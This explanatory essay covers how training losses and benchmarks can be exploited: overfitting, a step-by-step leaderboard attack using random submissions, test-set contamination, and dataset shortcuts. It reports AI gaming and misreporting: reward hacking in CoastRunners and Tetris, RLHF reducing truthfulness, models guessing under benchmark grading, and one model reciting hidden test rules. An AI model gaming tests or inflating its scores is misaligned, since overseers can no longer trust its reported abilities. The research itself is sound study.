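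Language models sometimes reproduce programmers' bugs exactly. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs that programmers had later fixed in Java projects. The study gave each model the code up to the faulty line and compared the line it wrote next with the buggy and corrected versions. The models wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones. On average, 44.44% of the buggy lines were identical to the original mistake, and for GPT-4o the share was 82.61%. The models may have memorised the old files, or they may assign high probability to mistakes that programmers commonly make. Either would count as good prediction under the training loss. The paper also reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do well on this task but are slow.

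### Does better prediction make behaviour worse?

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. They attribute the worse performance to imitation of undesirable patterns in only one of the winning tasks. That task tests modus tollens, the rule of logic by which "if John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John has no dog" together imply "John has no pet." People often get such arguments wrong. In most model families, the small models were right nearly 100% of the time and the large ones nearly 0%.

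This is weak evidence for imitation. The correct answer to every example was "Yes", so a growing tendency to answer "No" would produce the same curve even if the models had not copied a fallacy. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on the task. Another winning task, Memo Trap, may be a better illustration, although McKenzie and colleagues attribute its result to memorisation. Its prompt is an instruction to write a quotation ending in "heavy", followed by the words "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder", which nearly always follows those words in real text, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

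*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell with model size and then recovered in still larger models. Adding one worked example to the prompt made all the downward trends flat or U-shaped. But *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling on 115 problems, in areas such as mathematics and reading comprehension where popular misconceptions are a less likely cause. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it will imitate an error. The loss determines what the model should predict in a given context, but not which context a prompt will resemble.

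Developers can use that dependence. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence or line of the training text. They trained the model on all of it with the usual loss, then gave the model the "good" marker when it generated text. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining. The markers changed the training data, and therefore the target, while the loss formula stayed the same. The same scorer also judged the outputs, so part of the improvement could come from toxic text that it fails to detect.

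### Two claims about hallucination

Language models also state falsehoods that nobody has written, such as an invented date of birth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains these "hallucinations" with one argument about pretraining and another about how developers grade models, and the two arguments describe different failures.

They show that pretraining produces errors even if every statement in the corpus is true. Suppose a model must complete "was born on" for someone whose birthday the corpus never mentions. Its best option is to give each date a probability of about 1/365, for a log loss of 5.90 nats. The scoring rule rewards these probabilities because they accurately reflect the model's complete ignorance, but a reader sees only one sampled date, stated as a fact, and it is wrong 364 times in 365.

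Kalai and colleagues make this general by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task: judging whether a statement is valid, when half the test cases are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge if it accepts statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration. To get δ, they compare how much probability the model and the training distribution each give to the statements that the judge accepts. If the two differ, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the cross-entropy, so training tends to make δ small. A model that always says "I don't know" can avoid errors, but it is badly calibrated and has a high loss.

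For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If that share is 20%, a well-calibrated model should get at least about 20% wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some correction terms, so the guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million.

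These errors come from finite data rather than target misspecification, since a model that perfectly matched an error-free distribution would make none of them. Kalai and colleagues treat falsehoods already in the corpus separately, as "garbage in, garbage out", and TruthfulQA's misconceptions belong in that category. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala instead counts as a fact whatever the source documents could contain. Under that definition, a misconception from the corpus would not be a hallucination, but a true statement missing from the corpus would be.

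The second claim is that most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

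The usual benchmark grading can be gamed because it rewards a confident guess over an honest admission of uncertainty. Developers who choose or train models by these scores therefore select for guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is optimal under such grading. The claim that leaderboards cause hallucinations to persist is more speculative, because it depends on how companies behave. Neither claim shows that cross-entropy rewards bluffing, since overconfident probabilities raise the loss.

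### Is imitation safer than reward?

Some alignment researchers consider imitation safer than reward training, because an imitator will not deliberately do what its demonstrator would not do, while a model trained on reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it. The loss formula supports this distinction. Suppose no human player ever circles in the CoastRunners lagoon. An imitator that gives circling a probability of 1% adds 0.01 nats to its loss at every decision, with nothing to offset the increase, whereas the agent trained on the game's score gained points by circling.

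Some evidence suggests that reward training makes language models less truthful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims followed the facts it had been shown, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people like, lowered the figure from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's own estimates of the facts did not worsen by a similar amount, so it seems to have become less likely to report them. But Kalai and colleagues note that the same kind of training has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers.

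The argument depends largely on the word "deliberately", because imitators do produce things that their demonstrators would not. One reason is limited capacity. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that sees only the two previous words, so it has to make the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". If the two openings are equally common, its best prediction gives "her mind" and "his mind" a probability of 0.5 each, and half of its sentences then have mismatched pronouns that nobody would write.

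Generated text can also drift away from human text, because the model is trained only to continue human text but in use continues its own. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being one that no person would have written, 63% of 1,000-token answers contain at least one such token, and the rest of the answer then follows a context unlike the training text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) compares this to a self-driving car that copies human steering and slowly leaves the road. According to the theory the paper builds on, log loss keeps these errors from compounding if the family of models contains the true distribution. If it doesn't, efficient algorithms can reduce the problem only up to a point.

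Finally, a prompt may resemble nothing in the corpus. The expected loss gives no weight to contexts that never occur, so a model can match the corpus perfectly and still behave in any way in those contexts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers an ideal imitator that keeps every hypothesis about its demonstrator that the data allow. Using this imitator to constrain another model amounts to the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". In an unfamiliar situation, the data give little evidence about what the demonstrator would never do, so the rule forbids little.

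None of these errors lowers the model's loss, so the narrow claim still holds that pretraining does not push a model towards unwanted behaviour absent from its data. Relying on imitation for safety requires the broader claim that the model will do only what its demonstrators do, and real networks do not guarantee that. Even that guarantee would not be enough when the demonstrators are people who write on the internet, because some of them lie, cheat and write malware.

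Training a model to imitate text can also keep it from stating what it knows. Suppose a model had worked out a cure for the common cold, and a user typed "The cure for the common cold is". Existing text would most likely continue with a home remedy, a joke or a statement that there is none, so the real cure would be a bad prediction. Clever prompts help only if they suggest a kind of text in which the right answer is likely. For many prompts the best prediction is also true, such as 9 after "5 + 4 =", but better prediction stops making answers more accurate where people are wrong or don't know. A critic of pure imitation can add that developers might then need a more capable model to get the same usefulness, which brings its own risks.

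The proof also requires a fixed corpus. If people act on a model's predictions, or its outputs enter the next corpus, the frequencies it has to match depend on what it predicted. The proof does not cover a next-token predictor that developers later train with rewards.

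## Is overfitting an exploit of the training set?

Accurate probabilities provably score best on the expected loss, which is an average over everything the source could produce. But training lowers the loss on a finite sample, and a model can score well on that sample by learning patterns that appear in it only by chance.

Suppose the labels in a two-class problem are coin flips, so that every rule gets 50% of fresh examples right. A rule written down before 20 training examples are collected will, on average, get 10 of them right. Its training accuracy is therefore an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is correct on average. Now suppose a program generates 1,000 random rules and keeps the one that does best on the 20 examples. On average, the winner gets about 17 right (85%), but it will still get only 50% of fresh examples right. Its training accuracy is a biased estimate because the program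 chose the rule for its luck on this sample. A network's training loss is biased for the same reason when gradient descent has chosen the parameters to minimise that loss.

This is the selection effect from the equation M = G + error, where G is performance on fresh examples and the error is sampling noise. The effect shrinks as the sample grows. With 2,000 training examples, the best of the 1,000 rules would average only about 53.6% on them. But a neural network can express vastly more than 1,000 rules, so its training score might seem uninformative at any practical sample size.

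### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much noise a network can fit. They replaced all the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard image classifiers without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% on the training set, but got 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger network matched 95.20% of a million random labels.

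With random labels, the network's entire gain on the training set is overfitting, because nothing it learns can help it label a new picture. The target is still sound, because with unlimited randomly labelled pictures, the network with the lowest cross-entropy loss would give each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, which is accurate. Memorising the labels achieves a lower loss only because the training set is finite.

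The result upset the usual explanation of why networks work on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of this puzzle, points out that if networks could in effect express only simple rules, they would have had a high training error on the random labels. They fitted those labels almost perfectly, so this kind of simplicity can't be what makes them do well on real labels. Regularisation, which includes techniques such as penalising large weights to discourage overfitting, can't explain it either. Zhang and colleagues got the 85.75% with no such penalty, and their ImageNet network still matched about 90% of the random labels with regularisation turned on.

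Later work described a pattern called double descent. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's summary, the loss on fresh data falls, rises and then falls again while the training loss falls. Curve fitting gives some intuition for this. Exactly one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through ten given points, and it may swing wildly between them. With 10,000 coefficients, infinitely many polynomials pass through the points, and the training procedure determines which one is chosen. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent converges to a solution with small weights, which often behaves more moderately away from the training data. They don't regard this as a full explanation for deep networks.

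Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits its training set perfectly, noise included, and still predicts well. The random-label experiments contain a mild version. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the network memorised the wrong ones, but its test error rose steadily with the amount of corruption instead of jumping to chance level, so it had also learned from the correct labels. A training loss of zero is therefore poor evidence of how well a model predicts. Even the network trained on true labels was 14 percentage points less accurate on the test set than on the training set.

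### The dispute over Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call overfitting an instance of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the average loss on the training set and the goal is a low expected loss on data from the same source. Reducing the training loss also reduces the expected loss at first, because the two are similar, but stops doing so once they are no longer similar. Some machine-learning researchers go further and hold that efficiently optimising almost any proxy will eventually worsen results on the real goal. They hope that remedies for overfitting, such as stopping early or adding noise, might also help a school system that teaches to the test.

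Overfitting is a narrow instance of Goodhart's law. Critics object that the law also covers adversaries and interventions, which are absent when training on fixed examples, but an instance need not involve everything the law covers.

A better reason to distinguish overfitting from a wrong target is that more data affects them differently. Sampling noise averages out as the training set grows, so the finite-sample gap closes. But more tweets from the same annotators would not fix the hate-speech classifier, and a shortcut that works throughout the data source will also work on a new test set from that source.

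Developers also have an advantage against overfitting that people facing Goodhart's law usually lack: they can estimate the goal directly. In early stopping, a developer halts training when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise. An education ministry uses exam results as a proxy because it can't measure education this easily. Early stopping therefore transfers badly to cases where nobody can measure the goal. Double descent also weakens the stronger claim, because reducing the training loss further sometimes improves performance on fresh data again. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves say that their analysis falls short of explaining overfitting.

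Ordinary overfitting is thus only exploitation by selection, because training can find parameters that suit the sample without the network representing the loss. Overfitting is an instance of Goodhart's law if the law means only that optimising a proxy opens a gap between the proxy and the goal, but not if it implies that someone chose the wrong proxy.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

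A held-out test set gives an unbiased estimate only if the model doesn't depend on it. In machine-learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, people submit answers, see a score and submit again, so later submissions can carry information about the hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only this information. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and the organiser reports the percentage correct for each submission. A slightly strengthened version of the attack goes as follows.

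1. Submit 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list has an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.
2. Take every list that scored below 50% and flip all its answers. A list that scored 49.6% now scores 50.4%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the 1,000 lists now give.

The second step makes every list slightly better than chance. A normally distributed quantity lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean, so the average list now scores 50% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or 50.4%. On any one question, each list therefore has a 50.4% chance of being right, independently of the others. Of the 1,000 votes, 504 are expected to be correct, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.25), or 15.8. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 500 votes are correct, and 500 is about a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. A normal variable exceeds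 that level about 60% of the time, so the final submission should score about 60%.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them, which leaves about 500 lists in the vote and gives an expected score of about 57%.

Neither version learns anything about how questions relate to answers, so both remain at 50% on any questions the organiser hasn't scored. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, of which the public leaderboard used 4,000. The attack's score rose on those 4,000, while its accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

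Choosing the best of the 1,000 random lists would have gained much less, with an average score of 51.6%. For k submissions fixed in advance, a standard bound limits the probability that any score is off by more than ε to 2k·exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of questions. Here the chance that any of the 1,000 scores is off by more than 2.5 points is below 1%. The bound doesn't apply to the final submission because the attacker built it from the earlier scores. The attack's score also grows faster as lists are added. With 4,000 lists, it reaches about 69%, while the best single list reaches about 51.8%.

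The attack leaves the labels and the scoring rule unchanged, so it isn't exploitation by influence, though it may look like it. Someone who runs it on purpose is exploiting the test strategically, since they know how the scoring works and act on it. But the strategy is the person's, and the attack produces only a list of answers, with no model of the task behind it. An honest researcher could do something similar through selection alone, by trying many variants of a model, keeping those that happened to raise the test score and averaging their predictions. The inflated score would look the same in both cases.

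Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, announces a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. An attacker who submits random lists of labels therefore learns nothing from most of them. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions scored on n test examples, the leaderboard's error grows at most with the cube root of log(k)/n, apart from minor terms. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack produces an error that grows with the square root of k/n.

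### What happened to heavily used test sets

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test pictures for almost a decade, and the classifiers might have overfit to them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists this worry among the main criticisms of benchmarks. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked it by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using photographs from the same sources and following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

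The pattern of the drops did not fit overuse of the old test sets. Later models tended to lose less accuracy than earlier ones, even though they had had more opportunity to adapt to the old pictures. AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best model on the old test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, these results can't rule out a form of adaptation that inflated every model's score equally.

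Recht and colleagues suspected that their new pictures were slightly harder, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains how that could have happened. Around ten or more annotators had judged whether each picture showed the object in its label, and Recht and colleagues used the share who said yes to match new pictures to old ones. With so few annotators, the share was noisy. The new candidates came from a pool of lower average quality, so a high share was more likely to be due to chance for a candidate than for an ImageNet picture. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 annotators about each picture, the average share was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Selection for noise distorted the comparison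 by affecting which pictures entered the new test set, not which models were chosen.

Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it usually splits a hidden test set at random, shows participants their scores on one part and decides the winner on the other. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The scores agreed closely in most of them. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had tiny test sets or did not split them at random.

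So much reuse did little harm, even though 1,000 random submissions can gain ten points, partly because real competitors submit trained models, which leave much less room for luck. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, as its title indicates, emphasizes how similar those models are. Models that make the same mistakes get lucky on the same questions, so a thousand of them offer far fewer than a thousand independent chances. The 2019 paper also mentions a new test set for handwritten digits that likewise revealed no overfitting. Blum and Hardt add that researchers who build only on clear improvements are unknowingly following something like the Ladder. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst possible attack gains less when each question has many possible answers, as in ImageNet with its 1,000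 classes.

### Picking the best of many chatbots

This reassuring record comes from fixed test sets whose labels stayed out of training. Language models have made both conditions harder to meet.

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing people two anonymous answers to their prompt and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the best-scoring one. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) names OpenAI, Meta and Google among them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulated the effect of testing up to 50 private versions.

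The arithmetic is the same as for the random rules. If 50 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would overstate its version's true level by about 22 points on average. Testing only one version would avoid this inflation. Collecting more votes per version would reduce it, because it comes from sampling error.

Private testing can also find the version whose style voters like, and more votes would not remove that advantage. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform long, consequential tasks. To the extent that this is true, a developer who selects by Arena score has a target that is wrong as well as noisy. Selection among the models exploits both flaws, whatever the company intended.

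### When the test is in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is a simpler problem than adaptive reuse and can be much larger. It turns the test score into a training score, and the random-label experiments show that a model can have a high training score without having learned anything that generalizes.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in small language models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, trained on web text to which the researchers had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about ten copies made little difference to the models' answers. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to the ceiling. The scores fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised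 solutions without learning any mathematics that they could apply. Models this small can hardly solve such problems, and a larger one might learn something useful from the same text. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the contamination.

Researchers outside a company usually can't inspect its training data, but a model's output may reveal that the data included test questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four publicly available base models (pretrained only) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some models went on to produce other questions from the same test, word for word and with the correct answers. The paper counts a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with its reference answer and any options, and none of this had been in the prompt.

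Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, along with the reference solutions. In one problem it reproduced the misspelling "examble", which luck or general ability can't plausibly explain. It also recited 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Qin and colleagues then recalculated the models' scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 77.95 to 76.48. The adjusted scores may be too low, since a model might have solved some leaked questions unaided, or too high, since it might have memorised others that it never recited.

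If a test question appears in the pretraining corpus, reciting it is good next-token prediction, so the training loss works as usual. The error is to read the resulting benchmark score as a measure of ability. Qin and colleagues call training on a benchmark's questions "benchleaking" and tuning a model towards a benchmark without training on its questions "benchmaxxing". To look for benchmaxxing, they ran two models on 89 familiar programming tasks and on versions with altered requirements or starting code. Success rates fell from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These drops suggest benchmaxxing, but the altered tasks may simply be harder, as the new ImageNet pictures were.

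The case closest to strategic exploitation also comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't specify vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model output all four ranges that the hidden tests check. An automatic judge found that the model's output included apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks during normal solving, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In an earlier audit that Qin and colleagues cite, the model kept following such a rule after the auditors edited the task to contradict it. The model has evidently absorbed information about how the test scores it, and it acts on that information. But it presents the rules as part of its instructions, and a model that had only memorised which answers go with which task would do the same. Calling this strategic exploitation would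 require evidence that the model connects the rules with being scored.

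## Are dataset artifacts part of the target or a way around it?

A dataset artifact can let a network score well for the wrong reason without memorising anything, and a test set from the same source will contain the artifact too.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules into four nested classes. The first contains every possible rule. The second contains the rules that fit the training data, some of which overfit. The third contains those that also pass a test on new examples from the same source. The fourth contains the intended solution, which still works when the test examples differ systematically from the training examples. Shortcuts belong to the third class but not the fourth.

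They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by position. Counting white pixels would have worked too, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that the designers intended the network to use shape.

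Geirhos and colleagues also classify reward hacking as shortcut learning. Their example is an algorithm that was meant to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game to avoid losing. This grouping makes sense if the mismatch between the intended and learned solutions is what matters. But the classes describe only where a rule works, not whether training rewarded it more than the intended rule. In the star pictures, a rule based on shape would have fitted as well as one based on location, so training rewarded both equally. Why networks then choose the shortcut is a separate question. In other datasets, using the artifact lowers the training loss because the rest of the input leaves the label uncertain.

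### Why an ideal predictor would read the hospital marker

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of chest scans from two hospitals. At hospital A, 40% of the patients have pneumonia, and at hospital B, 5% do. Each scan carries a marker that identifies the hospital. One scan shows a faint shadow that is three times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in a patient without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease by three:

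- At hospital A, odds of 40 to 60 become 120 to 60, a probability of 67%.
- At hospital B, odds of 5 to 95 become 15 to 95, a probability of 14%.

If a network ignored the marker, its best prediction for every scan with such a shadow would be a probability of 47%. Its expected cross-entropy loss on these scans would be 0.691 nats, compared with 0.546 for a network that used the marker. More scans from the same two hospitals would not change this, because cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities, which here depend on the hospital.

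In general, if Y is the label, A the artifact and X the rest of the input, reading the artifact lowers the best achievable loss by

I(Y; A | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, A),

where H is the uncertainty about the label that remains on average. The saving is zero if X already settles the label, as the shape of a star does. It is positive whenever the intended evidence is incomplete and the artifact says something more about the label.

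Suppose a third hospital, where 5% of patients have pneumonia, uses the same kind of marker as hospital A. The network gives a scan with the faint shadow a 67% probability of pneumonia instead of the correct 14%, because it still applies hospital A's base rate.

Whether this makes the target wrong depends on what the designers wanted. Base rates are legitimate evidence, and a doctor at hospital A should also be quicker to suspect pneumonia than a doctor at hospital B. If only these two hospitals will use the network, and they want accurate probabilities, a model that uses the marker is what the designers intended. If the designers wanted a model that bases its predictions on the lungs and works at other hospitals, the target is misspecified.

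### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied a real version of this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive scan above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, because more than 90% of the positive scans came from Mount Sinai.

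A network trained on scans from both systems reached 0.931 on a combined test set and 0.815 at Indiana, which had contributed no training data. Much of this gap probably comes from the shortcut inflating the 0.931 rather than harming performance at Indiana. Knowing the hospital system can't help to rank patients within that system, and the same network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Networks trained on a single system scored lower at Indiana, at 0.756 and 0.725.

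In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues isolated the effect of differences in prevalence between the two systems. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on combined test | AUC at Indiana |
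|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the disease, the networks scored higher on the combined test and lower at Indiana than in the balanced case. The growing gap between the two columns is solid evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict the disease. The decline at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 positive scans and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

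A network trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of a typical NIH scan were enough on their own to identify the source, so cropping out the tokens would not have hidden it. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and the two groups had different rates of pneumonia.

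Zech and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting, because every score came from patients the network had not seen in training. The labels also differed between hospitals. A Mount Sinai scan counted as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, while NIH's labelling was less likely to count such a scan. The hospital therefore predicted how scans were labelled as well as who was ill, and some of the network's apparent skill may have come from predicting the labelling.

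Testing at another hospital does not catch every artifact. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube to treat it, and a network could learn to detect the tube. That rule might work at every hospital, yet it would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by whether it fails on systematically different data, but deciding which differences matter requires knowing what the model is for.

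### The clues annotators leave

Text datasets contain artifacts that come from the people who wrote them. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). To build the large datasets for this task, researchers gave crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions for one dataset, SNLI, suggested "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral.

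Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis. The question can't be answered without the premise, so the classifier should do little better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, that guess is right about 34% of the time, but the classifier was right 67% of the time. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, the classifier reached about 53%, against about 35% for the most common label. The workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use words such as "nobody" and "never" in contradictions, make entailments vaguer by replacing "dog" with "animal", and lengthen neutral sentences with a purpose or a cause. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a parallel study by Poliak and colleagues, in which hypothesis-only models did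 better than guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

A clue in the data need not affect a model that can see both sentences. *UNMASK* (2026) formalizes this distinction. It defines an artifact as an attribute a and label y for which P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), and treats the attributes a trained model relies on as a possibly smaller set. The separation is useful, but the inequality alone can't show that an attribute is spurious, because a real sign of pneumonia satisfies it too. Showing that requires knowledge of the task and of how people produced the data.

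Gururangan and colleagues checked whether models relied on these clues by splitting the test questions into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models given both the premise and the hypothesis scored 93.4% on the first group of SNLI questions and 72.7% on the second. This suggests that the models used the clues, though questions without obvious clues may also be harder for other reasons.

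Their paper supports reading artifacts either as a way around the target or as part of it. It asks to what extent models are "gaming" the task by detecting artifacts, but it also points out that artifacts do not make any single example incorrect, since a hypothesis with "nobody" may truly contradict its premise. The fault is in the distribution of the examples, so an annotator checking them one at a time would find nothing to correct. Deleting the easy examples doesn't reliably help. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in the other two classes, where it becomes a clue.

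These clues resemble the hospital marker because the workers knew which label they had to produce before they wrote the sentence. When the relation between the two sentences is debatable, the style of the hypothesis is evidence of which label the worker was asked for, and an ideal predictor of the recorded label would use it. When the relation is clear, the style is only an alternative to reading the sentences.

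### Artifacts in the training of language models

Replacing crowdworkers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also predict labels from the hypothesis alone when language models had written the data. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may share biases that differ from the crowdworkers'.

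Current models are also still sensitive to the old clues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight language models on new inference questions based on text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have memorised. Some questions imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues. With all the nouns deleted, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the imitations and 37–57% on the others. With only nouns and verbs kept, which removes words such as "not", all seven models tested kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the questions that avoided the clues. Yet when the sentences were intact, every model answered at least 93% of those questions correctly. The models can evidently draw the inference, and fall back on clues when the sentences no longer make sense. These results don't show where in training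 the models picked up the clues.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied training directly by planting an artifact in fine-tuning data. They gave each type of fact, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, its own sentence structure, with deliberately neutral wording like "X has an association with Y". They then trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 such examples. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual structure but only 40% in a structure borrowed from another type. It still gave the trained answer 93% of the time when key words were replaced with antonyms that reversed the sentence's meaning.

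The models clearly learned the link between structure and subject matter, but it is less clear whether they should have avoided it. Because the wording was neutral, a sentence saying that a film "has an association with" something could call for its director, genre or country, and the structure was a main clue to which one the dataset recorded. An ideal predictor would have used that clue, just as it would use the hospital marker. The borrowed structure also made some questions ambiguous, so part of the drop from 94% to 40% may come from reasonable answers that were not the expected ones. The antonym result does not depend on this ambiguity, so it is stronger evidence that the models relied on structure instead of meaning.

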